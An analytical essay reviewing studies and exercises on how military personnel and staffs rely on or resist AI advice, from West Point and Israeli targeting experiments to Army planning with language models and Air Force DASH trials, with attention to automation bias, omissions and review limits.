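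The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. But in the model of wrong-advice trials, being at West Point significantly predicted who made the error, while background in AI, practice scores and trust in AI did not. Something other than AI teaching may therefore explain the difference. The cadets were all at one American academy, whereas the civilians lived in nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became widely known in that time. Finally, the cadets had volunteered after their course director emailed them offering a small amount of course credit, so they may have taken the task more seriously than members of a survey panel.

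Horowitz is careful about extending the result to other soldiers. He describes the cadets' training as "probably not representative of the average military right now" in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The cadets were about 22 years old on average and had never commanded a unit. The experiment gives a reason to think that military people can resist a machine's bad advice, at least under favourable conditions, but it is little evidence of how often colonels do.

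### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

The largest military study tested people closer to the real decision. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

Participants decided whether to approve strikes, and the researchers varied the source of the intelligence. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers suggested that personnel might either defer to the AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would be held responsible for a mistake.

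In a study summarised by Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, cadets and soldiers approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky doesn't give the size of the gap and notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

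The second experiment gave participants more information. A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), who had read the paper, says the strike scenarios included three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky writes that the gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants had more detailed information, though the abstract describes only a reduction. According to the blog commenter, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. So the source of a recommendation was one of several influences, and some of the others were unrelated to the evidence for the target.

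This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence that they scrutinise the machine enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approved 90% of strikes proposed by human analysts and 80% of identical strikes proposed by the AI. They would have shown a preference for the analysts but still approved four in five of the AI's proposals, and whether that was too many would depend on how many deserved approval. Commanders already take a great deal on trust from human staffs, so they can trust a machine somewhat less than a staff officer and still trust it a lot.

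"Aversion" also implies that the machine deserved more trust than it got. A soldier who knows little about how a system picks its targets, and who hesitates longest when civilians are likely to die, may be behaving well. Calling this hesitation a mistake would require knowing that the system's intelligence was at least as reliable as the analysts'.

The higher approval with explanations can also be read in two ways. The explanations may have prompted people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, which is the abstract's interpretation, or they may have led people to check the recommendations less. Pilots who received fuller explanations from NASA's diversion planner agreed with it more and checked its recommendations less. Scenarios with planted errors would distinguish the two readings, since thoughtful people should approve more of the sound strikes without approving more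 of the unsound ones.

One of Schneier's readers wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching, given reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some machine-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. The question is fair for any experiment on killing, because survey participants can refuse a strike without a superior demanding to know why, and nobody is waiting for the next target.

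Senior American officers have expressed similarly conditional views. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports Paul Lushenko's October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which described AI systems with different features. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. Lushenko sees this as contradicting the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. These officers are much closer to real commanders than West Point cadets are, but they were rating hypothetical systems, and people who value human control in a survey may still approve a plan without scrutiny when they are tired.

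### Labels on a gunner's screen

Participants in an Australian experiment apparently took little notice of the machine. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers in 2024 to play a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. The trainees had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

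Each participant watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot. In half of the clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had text labels like those from Athena AI, a commercial program that detects and names objects on a screen. These labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

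In the first round, with 54 participants, the labels made no significant difference to whether people shot correctly. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 participants, but the labels still made no significant difference. With clear footage, participants decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with correct labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. With blurred footage, they did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%). The researchers attribute these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but the percentages average exactly to the overall scores in the report, so they almost certainly cover both kinds of clip.

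When the footage was clear, about half of the participants said correct labels had no effect on them. When it was blurred, 37.7% said correct labels had helped and 45.2% said incorrect ones had affected them negatively. Many reported that they stopped trusting the labels altogether after noticing one mistake, much as Dietvorst and colleagues described in their work on algorithm aversion. Participants remained confident in their own decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

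Participants' own judgement was not always more reliable than the machine's labels. The camera had an unusual shape, and many participants took it for a weapon. For a stranger in military clothing, in clear footage with an incorrect label, the researchers' model predicts a correct decision 94% of the time if the stranger held a rifle but only 32% of the time if the stranger held the camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of participants would have shot someone holding a camera, which is hard to reconcile with the report's description of them elsewhere as hesitant to pull the trigger. A correct label could have saved a life in these clips, but the model estimates a single effect of labelling across all the cabin clips, so it doesn't measure whether correct labels helped with the camera in particular.

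The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that there was no difference. In the blurred round, 27 people each saw six clips of each kind, so each analysis had only 162 decisions, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The instructions may also have weakened the labels' influence. In their article on the same experiments, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that they told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong. They think this may have led some people to ignore the labels. The warning didn't help participants decide which labels to believe.

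### From a yes or no to a finished plan

By contrast, the computer's suggestion strongly influenced the route the Ohio State pilots chose, at least on the Portland flight. Soldiers may be warier than airline pilots, especially about killing. But the tasks also differed in ways that would make a machine's influence smaller or harder to see in the targeting experiments.

The most important difference at West Point was that cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and the screen then reminded them of that answer. Making an independent first judgement protected Yan's trainee teachers against misleading advice, so the procedure may explain some of the cadets' resistance. It can't explain the gap between the cadets and the civilians, because both groups followed it, but it could have lowered both groups' error rates. A commander who opens a finished draft doesn't get this protection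 unless the headquarters arranges it.

Early commitment can't explain the Australian result, because the labels appeared on the footage while participants were still deciding. But all these tasks ended in a single choice between two answers, which makes disagreement obvious. A cadet who has answered "friendly" and sees the AI answer "enemy" knows at once that one of them is wrong and which question to look at again.

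The brigade's draft order for the river crossing contained 20 decisions. To copy the West Point procedure, the commander would have to make each decision before opening the draft. The draft would then have to show every disagreement beside the commander's answer. This procedure would still miss the ford unless somebody had put it on the list of questions. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure omissions of this kind.

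In the Israeli experiments, participants could only approve or refuse a target that somebody had already selected, and couldn't look for a different one. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank analysis of such tools, describes an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, picks one and then asks the system for ways to strike it. The system has therefore shaped the decision before a human authorises the attack. Even an officer who was strongly averse to the AI and refused half of its proposals might never consider a target or an option that it left out.

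Refusing is also much easier in an experiment, where the Israeli participants could turn down a strike and move on. Turning down a draft order delays the brigade, so a commander who distrusts the machine as much as those participants did might still sign. The distrust could show up instead as heavy editing, probably of particular passages. The Israeli personnel were most cautious about the AI when civilian lives were visibly at stake. A commander with the same instincts would read closely the paragraph on blowing the bridges, where refugees might be crossing, and might skim a line about the depth of the water.

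The machines in these experiments were also wrong more often than a headquarters would tolerate. About half the AI's advice at West Point was wrong, as were half the labels in the Australian experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So a planning tool that had been right for three weeks would be harder to doubt than the machines that advised the cadets and trainee officers.

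The cadets worked alone, and nobody had told them how much weight to give the AI. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would produce the same bad decisions even if no individual was biased. If a headquarters requires its staff to start from the machine's draft, a sceptical officer has to resist the procedure as well as the draft's influence.

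## Two US Army staffs planning with language models

A headquarters can use a language model before or after it has a plan. At the US Army War College in July 2025, a team of officers asked a model for a plan and worked from the result. At Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, a brigade staff worked out its own plan and had a model write it up as an order.

Nearly everything published about the two staffs comes from people who ran the exercises or took part in them. Neither account includes a second team that did the same job in the opposite order, so both are case histories rather than experiments. But these officers were planning together as a staff, unlike the pilots and cadets.

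### A plan that ignored its resources

The US Army War College's war gamers had already used Donovan, Scale AI's planning software, for a week in May 2025. They used it in a secret-level game for a theatre army, the Army headquarters responsible for a whole region. The college's *Issue Papers* describe the game as the first classified one about war plans at the theatre-army level.

Donovan did poorly at some basic planning tasks. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan had no built-in ability to calculate, so the movement times it gave were guesses. It also couldn't reason about geography, and it lost track of earlier exchanges unless somebody managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences did not let the government fund improvements, so these weaknesses remained.

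On 18 July a team on a course for theatre-army staff used Donovan in a game about the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that Donovan ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then more than a year old. Because of the earlier experience, the organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI. The players asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the organisers permitted it, which was still early in the game.

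The plan they got looked sound but didn't account for resource limits. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the flawed proposal anchored the team, delayed necessary changes and nearly made it lose the game.

The remark is a clear case of automation bias, because the player was still relying on Donovan after the team had found the tool's mistake. But it is only one player's remark, and the team did find the mistake. The evidence of anchoring is weaker, because a shortage can also go unnoticed for half an hour in a human planner's draft, and Wilcox and Metcalf describe no comparable plan made without Donovan. They call the evidence from their games "anecdotal and experiential".

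The players started without the AI, which could have let them form an independent judgement first. But the account doesn't mention them writing down a plan of their own, so they may have had little to compare with the AI's finished plan when it arrived.

### A policy rewritten, with Taiwan missing

Army strategists on their basic course had also used Donovan in an exercise at the college on 1 July, in which they had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students settled on a policy far less aggressive than the one Donovan first recommended. Anyone measuring how much of Donovan's advice survived would probably have concluded that the students had thought for themselves.

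Yet neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, as the lead facilitator pointed out at the end. This was a large omission, because Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and how hard Washington can safely respond depends partly on what might happen there. The students revised the proposal thoroughly and argued about how strongly to respond, but they didn't add to the interests that the response had to protect.

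Donovan probably didn't create that frame. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the facilitator remarked that student proposals had been leaving it out ever since it dropped out of the news, so the habit seems older than this exercise. But Donovan failed to bring Taiwan up. The risk is that a group that has consulted a machine may feel it has had a second opinion, even though the machine worked from the same papers and had the same gap.

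Wilcox and Metcalf go further, arguing that generative AI can only extend patterns from its training data and that no amount of prompting would have produced an unforeseen insight. One exercise isn't enough evidence for that conclusion. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included a great deal about China and Taiwan. Nothing in the account shows that anyone asked Donovan what the proposals had left out, and that question might have been enough to produce such an insight.

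It is also hard to tell whether Donovan's aggressive opening influenced the students, because the distance between the draft and the final version doesn't show what they would have chosen without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Donovan's draft was a 9 on a ten-point scale of severity and the students ended at 5. If they would have chosen 3 on their own, the draft raised their response by two points, even though they cut its severity almost in half. If they would have chosen 5 anyway, it had no effect.

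Much newer models also leave things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on mission analysis. The four researchers, three of whom work for Scale AI, gave each model ten to twelve documents for each of ten invented crises and asked for a staff brief on each crisis. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements covering what a sound brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. Another AI model graded the briefs, and it agreed with a panel of four military planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

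The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main runs, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the writer had to infer. About 60% of the missed requirements were plain omissions, where, in the researchers' words, "there is no wrong sentence to detect." Only 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported statements, although the researchers' keyword method couldn't classify another 28%.

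In one brief, Claude Opus 5 referred three times to a paragraph naming seven governments that might help, but called them only "willing regional partners". A reviewer who looked up the references would have found that they were all genuine. The briefs also contained outright mistakes, typically three to five that the experts had flagged in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A careful reader has some chance of catching these mistakes.

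The test has no human baseline, because a planning team would need a week or more to write one such brief. A tired staff might omit just as much. Reviewing the machine's text line by line is a poor way for a commander to find what is missing from it.

### A spoken plan and a written order

The Fort Polk brigade, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, was at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where visiting brigades fight a mock enemy in one of the Army's most realistic exercises. Three captains on its staff described the exercise in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

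Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer spent twenty minutes talking through a complicated defence into a headset. He covered the ground, the routes, the objectives and the alternatives if events went differently. The intelligence and fire support officers added details, and a program transcribed what they all said. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's operations order, in the format that Army doctrine requires.

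The plans officer had already developed the courses of action by hand, at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The captains think people should do this step, because choosing where to concentrate forces and which risks to accept is part of command. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a more practical reason in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so aren't good at developing courses of action, though he thought AI could help test them.

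Bell's reason is a judgement about the software's ability, which a better model could overturn, but the captains' reason would still apply even if the software planned brilliantly. If the brigade keeps AI out of this step only because the software is weak, one impressive demonstration may persuade it to let AI in.

Because the staff planned first, they had something to check the draft against. If the draft put a battalion on the wrong side of a hill, the plans officer could see that it contradicted what he had said. The transcript was in effect an independent first judgement, far more detailed than a note of which bank to defend. The draft may have swayed him in other ways, but it could hardly have given him the main idea of the defence, because he had supplied it himself.

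The protection doesn't cover details that nobody dictated. Twenty minutes of ordinary speech comes to about 3,000 words, and a brigade order needs unit names, timings and map references that a speaker is likely to skip. The AI tool had to take those from other documents or make them up, and it sometimes made them up.

The staff had also used AI well before the dictation, to extract the brigade's tasks, constraints and deadlines when the division's order arrived. During mission analysis, they used another tool to draft structured products and then refined them, so the operations officer went into the briefing with a working document. The captains consider this mostly clerical work, with people still validating the essential tasks and judging the assumptions and risks. In the invented river crossing, though, the staff ruled out the ford during mission analysis, so a commander who then draws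 every course of action by hand will still leave it unguarded.

The captains write that a staff with a structured draft and a deadline "behaves fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as a recommendation, and they may well be right about the time it saves. But readers are also most likely to anchor on a draft when it is structured and they have a deadline.

One of the brigade's other uses of AI carries less of this risk. The executive officer had a tool write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The staff still have to find the answers themselves, and a question can draw their attention to something missing from the plan, as one about Taiwan could have done for the strategists at the War College.

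### What the section chiefs caught

The captains report that the AI's output contained wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement. It gave control measures, such as boundaries and checkpoints, plausible names that weren't in the original order. Some travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes, which fits the War College's experience of asking Donovan for movement times. The captains warn that any one of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous. They say the section chiefs, who head the parts of the staff, caught the errors by refusing to treat the AI's output as already checked.

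The section chiefs may also have had reasonable time to review the draft. The brigade issued three complete orders, each after roughly 23 hours, and kept to the rule of leaving two-thirds of the available time to the battalions. If the dictated order followed that schedule, its first draft was ready by about the thirteenth hour, some ten hours before the order was issued. The staff had plenty of other work to do in those hours, but they would not have had to approve the plan as soon as it appeared.

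The account describes the kinds of error but doesn't count them. It can't include the errors that everyone missed, though a second, independent check would have allowed an estimate. The captains could have written the same article whether the section chiefs caught 40 errors out of 42 or 40 out of 80. The rotation shows that these tools make serious mistakes and that alert officers catch some of them, but the account doesn't give the share of the drafted text, or of the errors, that remained after the staff's changes.

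Even the simpler figures are uncertain. The captains say the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice of the coming mission, within an hour of hearing from the division, but Bell told reporters it took less than half an hour. They may have meant different orders, or Bell may have been quoting the best case.

Bell also said that the battalions had their orders 72 hours early, which gave them time to rehearse and build a defence that held against three chemical attacks. The result is encouraging, and time to rehearse plausibly explains it. But the brigade had spent a year building AI into its staff work, and no comparable brigade fought the same battle without it. The time saved on drafting could also have improved the defence even if some errors had stayed in the order.

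### Trials at the staff colleges

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches planning to mid-career officers. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis with very little AI, while two others built a set of AI agents to produce the same briefing. The fourteen took about five hours, and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the larger group used about 70 hours of officers' time and the pair used four.

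The organisers rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. Because they used the human briefing as the standard, a point that both teams missed would count as agreement. Donovan and the students would have scored 100% on Taiwan by the same measure.

The setup could also have made omissions harder to repair, because the last agent wrote the slides from the other agents' summaries, with no direct access to the original scenario. If an earlier agent had left out the ford, the last one could not have restored it. The AI briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments, and the article attributes this to gaps in the agents' instructions, which another language model had written. Nobody planned from the AI briefing, so the experiment can't show whether it would have anchored a staff.

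A trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College better shows when officers turn to a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in which a few students had access to one. According to surveys and the vendor's usage records, they used it most in the early stages, especially mission analysis. They were also keener to use it outside their own specialities. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when playing a supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant. Groups also tended to settle questions by talking to one another.

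These habits are sensible ways to use a reference tool, but they can make review less dependable. The students used the machine most when framing the problem, the stage at which an early suggestion can narrow the search, as it did for the pilots. They were also keenest to use it on the subjects where they were least able to notice a gap. Chapa and Cantu recommend that teams stop at set points to compare their own analysis with the AI's. That would preserve some independence if the team writes its analysis first.

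Officers don't accept everything the AI produces. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes a November 2025 war game in which 32 officers at the Army's staff college used AI to work out the results of each turn. They repeatedly corrected it, for example by making enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated them. In the sixth turn, the AI identified a fuel shortage that the supply planners had not yet recognised. In the July game, by contrast, the players found the resource problem that the AI had missed.

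The article, by instructors and students at the college, says that this human control preserved the game's credibility. But its figures raise some doubt about how thoroughly the officers checked the results. Each result was usually 800 to 1,200 words long, and the officers validated it in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. Most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. The officers could have divided the text among themselves, but probably no one read all of it in that time.

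Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a turn in another of the college's war games, in which three friendly companies fought more than five enemy companies. In the AI's result, the friendly side kept 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The planners thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The AI's explanation fully counted the available aircraft and artillery, and the planners realised they had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would achieve little.

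This is the best example in these trials of AI output broadening a staff's view of a problem, and it happened because the staff disagreed with the output and questioned it. The article overstates the evidence when it says that further runs proved the AI's logic sound. When the organisers weakened the air and artillery support, the AI's estimate of friendly combat power fell to between 55% and 70%. This shows that the output changed sensibly with the inputs, but it doesn't show that the 75% figure was realistic. Earlier in the same game, the AI's results had consistently favoured the friendly side when the prompts were detailed. The planners may have been right to change their minds, but their only evidence was the AI's own explanation.

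Machine drafting can also give reviewers more to read. In a two-week exercise with 61 students, the college used AI to play the headquarters above a division. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, but in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. A reader with the same amount of time would have to read about seven times as fast.

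Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, had ten civilian employees of a simulation company protect a site from a series of threats, with and without an assistant that suggested the next step. Participants typically asked the assistant only one detailed question per session, yet spent about a fifth of their time looking at it. They resolved no more threats with its help, and in the busier sessions they investigated 67% of threats with it and 84% without it. The group was small, had no military experience and used an unpolished prototype, but unlike the staff-college trials, this study compared the same people with and without AI. It didn't vary whether they planned before seeing the advice, so, like those trials, it can't settle whether the advice anchored them.

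### Keeping the draft

None of the published accounts of these exercises compares the machine's draft with the version the officers finally used. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a civilian study, comes closer. It gave 20 professionals half an hour with an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without intervention, the agent would invent a stand-in for leaving from some of the data and then predict it from the same data, which gave an accuracy of around 90% that looked impressive but was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this kind of error. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to hand in an invalid solution.

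The participants then worked without AI. They all improved the same flawed plan and assessed the same analysis, so the researchers could compare different people's edits. A military version of the study could give several staffs the same machine-written order, with known errors in it, and keep every version they produced.

The Fort Polk method would make part of this easy, because dictation leaves a record. A brigade could save the transcript, the machine's first draft and the order as issued. Comparing the transcript with the draft would show what the software added or lost, and comparing the draft with the issued order would show what the staff changed. Neither comparison would reveal a ford that nobody had mentioned, so the brigade would also need a plan from officers who had worked only from the division's order and the map.

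## AI planning tools in US Air Force trials

The officers at the War College and Fort Polk had good reason to distrust the machine's output, because they found serious mistakes in it. But a machine may also plan better than its reviewers, and then a commander who changes its plan will often make it worse. The US Air Force has the best-known evidence for this. In 2025 it held three trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams built planning tools and military crews tried them in simulated battles.

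### Six thousand options in an hour

The second trial, in July 2025, tested software for choosing weapons. Given an identified target, the software had to find the best available way to destroy it, which could be one aircraft with one bomb or a combination of weapons, spy planes and data links. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write the code. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reported that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

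Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force group behind the trials, said the software made errors about as often as people did. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who also worked on the trials, described some of the mistakes as subtle rather than blatant. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that picked a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy. Such a plan looks normal on a screen, so a reviewer has to think of the weather to notice the error.

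At one minute each, the 6,000 solutions the software produced in an hour would take 100 hours to review, so keeping up would take 100 people. The tools therefore ranked their own solutions according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. An officer who spends a minute on each of the top three solutions to each of 20 problems would review 60 solutions in an hour, or 1% of the total, and the other 99% would go unreviewed because of their ranking.

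The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the July 2025 call for bids for the third trial, predicted more courses of action than people could analyse by hand. Ohlund has since compared the software to a good staff officer who prepares a "menu of decisions" for the general. Human staffs prepare menus too, but a commander can ask a staff officer what else they considered and expect a short answer.

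Most of the discarded solutions were probably inferior or nearly identical to the top-ranked ones, and a list of options can also prompt people to consider ones they would have overlooked. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the July trial, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a space-based sensor might do the job without putting the crew at risk. The trial made him consider options from outside the Air Force. The software may therefore include some options the reviewer would miss and miss others the reviewer would consider. A headquarters could get some idea of what the ranking hides by having an officer examine a few dozen randomly chosen low-ranked options. That wouldn't expose an assumption shared by all 6,000, such as one based on data that wrongly lists a ford as impassable.

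### 97% against 48%

The third trial, in September 2025, involved fuller plans. American, Canadian and British personnel worked out courses of action for problems such as an air strike, aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and a disabled Navy vessel adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reported that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best software took under a minute, and 97% of its options met that standard.

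Many conditions limit what those numbers show about which plan a commander should trust, and Ohlund volunteered most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, given them about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software had the same material, but the company whose tool scored 97% had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that the tool could process them. The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the people as a group. The Air Force hasn't published scores for the other tools, or the number of plans behind either percentage.

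The Air Force rated the plans itself and hasn't said who the raters were, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how they defined "viable". The closest thing to a definition comes from a forerunner of DASH held in September 2024, which set the same kind of problem. In the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024), Colonel Christopher Cannon, then the team's leader, said the machine shouldn't overlook options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". If the 2025 raters used roughly that standard, 97% of the plans could have worked. Some of those may still have been poor choices, and the percentage doesn't show how often the software's first choice was the one an experienced commander would have wanted.

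If the raters checked plans against the same 20 pages that the software had read, they would have missed any error in those pages. Weather is a particular worry after the infrared example from July. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand, and the software may have had little opportunity to repeat the July mistake.

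Even with these caveats, the gap between 97% and 48% is large. Unfamiliar problems, too much to read and very little time hurt the human planners, and these conditions are common in war, so it would be odd to assume that people keep their advantage there.

The trial can't show how the software's plans affected the people who received them. The Air Force has published no figure for how often operators accepted, edited or rejected a plan. Its call for bids didn't list this among the questions the trial would answer, though it did list how confident the operator was in the solution. The closest thing to evidence is First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen's remark, in Henley's account, that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her remark suggests that she changed some of them, but not how much or whether her changes helped. Researchers could determine both from a log of each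 plan as proposed and as finally approved, with a viability rating for each version.

Later trials haven't filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second matched weapons to it, and the third built courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley said in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software, but the operators were not independent judges of tools they had spent two weeks helping to build.

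Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each run as it happened, but gives no results for speed, viability or acceptance. Ohlund said the aim was now to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Raters will find it harder to agree on which answers to such problems are viable.

Linking tools together also makes a high score less reassuring. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force team's model of planning has 13 steps towards an executable plan, one of which is generating courses of action. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, only about 67% of the plans would be error-free.

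### Why good reviewers stop objecting

If software matched the best tool in the third trial, 97 of every 100 plans would be viable and 3 would not. A careful officer who objected to 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones would raise about 12 objections, of which on average 2.4 would be justified and 9.7 mistaken. The 80% and 10% rates are invented, and they may overstate how well an officer would judge plans under the pressure of a DASH trial.

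The same officer would look very different beside worse software:

| Viable plans out of 100 | Justified objections | Mistaken objections | Share of objections that are mistaken | Bad plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 7 | 23% | 6 |
| 90 | 8 | 9 | 53% | 2 |
| 97 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 80% | 0.6 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. Better software leaves fewer bad plans to find, so the mistaken objections swamp the justified ones.

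A colleague who approved everything in the last row would be right 97 times out of 100, while the careful officer would be right about 90 times. The officer would soon notice this, because each mistaken objection delays an order while somebody checks the plan and reports that it was fine. The benefit of being careful is much harder to see, because only about one plan in 33 is bad. A brigade that issued three orders per exercise, as the one at Fort Polk did, would get a bad plan about once every eleven exercises. An officer can spend a whole posting raising mistaken objections and never catch anything important. The commander sees this too and starts to dismiss the objections, so the check is lost even though both are responding reasonably to what they have seen.

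How the officer handles a flagged plan matters as much as how often the objections are right. If the officer replaces all 12 flagged plans with human ones, which are viable only 48% of the time, the total falls from 97 viable plans to about 93, so the review does harm. Investigating the 12 and repairing only the bad ones raises the total to more than 99. Discarding a flagged plan helps only if its replacement is more likely to work, and in this example four out of five flagged plans were good.

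This is the best argument for restraint in editing a machine's plan. It is a weaker argument for leaving the plan unread, since the careful officer still catches four out of five bad plans, and a single bad plan could cause more deaths than a great many delays.

### How people handle an imperfect adviser

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, measured how people respond to advice of varying reliability in a task much like the ones in DASH. Eighteen people used automated aids to pair enemy units with the friendly units that should engage them. Some of the aids recommended engagements, while another only organised the information people needed to choose for themselves. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

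Sound advice made people faster. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60% reliability, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. A likely reason for the difference at 80% is that someone given distances has to work out the answer anyway and may notice a mistake, whereas someone given a recommendation has to decide to doubt it first. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let people inspect the underlying data.

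Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave a version of the task to 100 young adults in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a study mainly about a gene. Participants had ten seconds to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose the artillery to attack it. On average, participants were right about 83% of the time without help and about 89% of the time with an aid that was itself right 80% of the time.

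The aid improved their decisions even though it was slightly less accurate than they were on their own. They can't have accepted every recommendation, because that would have scored 80%. The group that was better at resisting wrong advice also made more use of a button that showed the distances behind each recommendation. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone did the unaided trials first.

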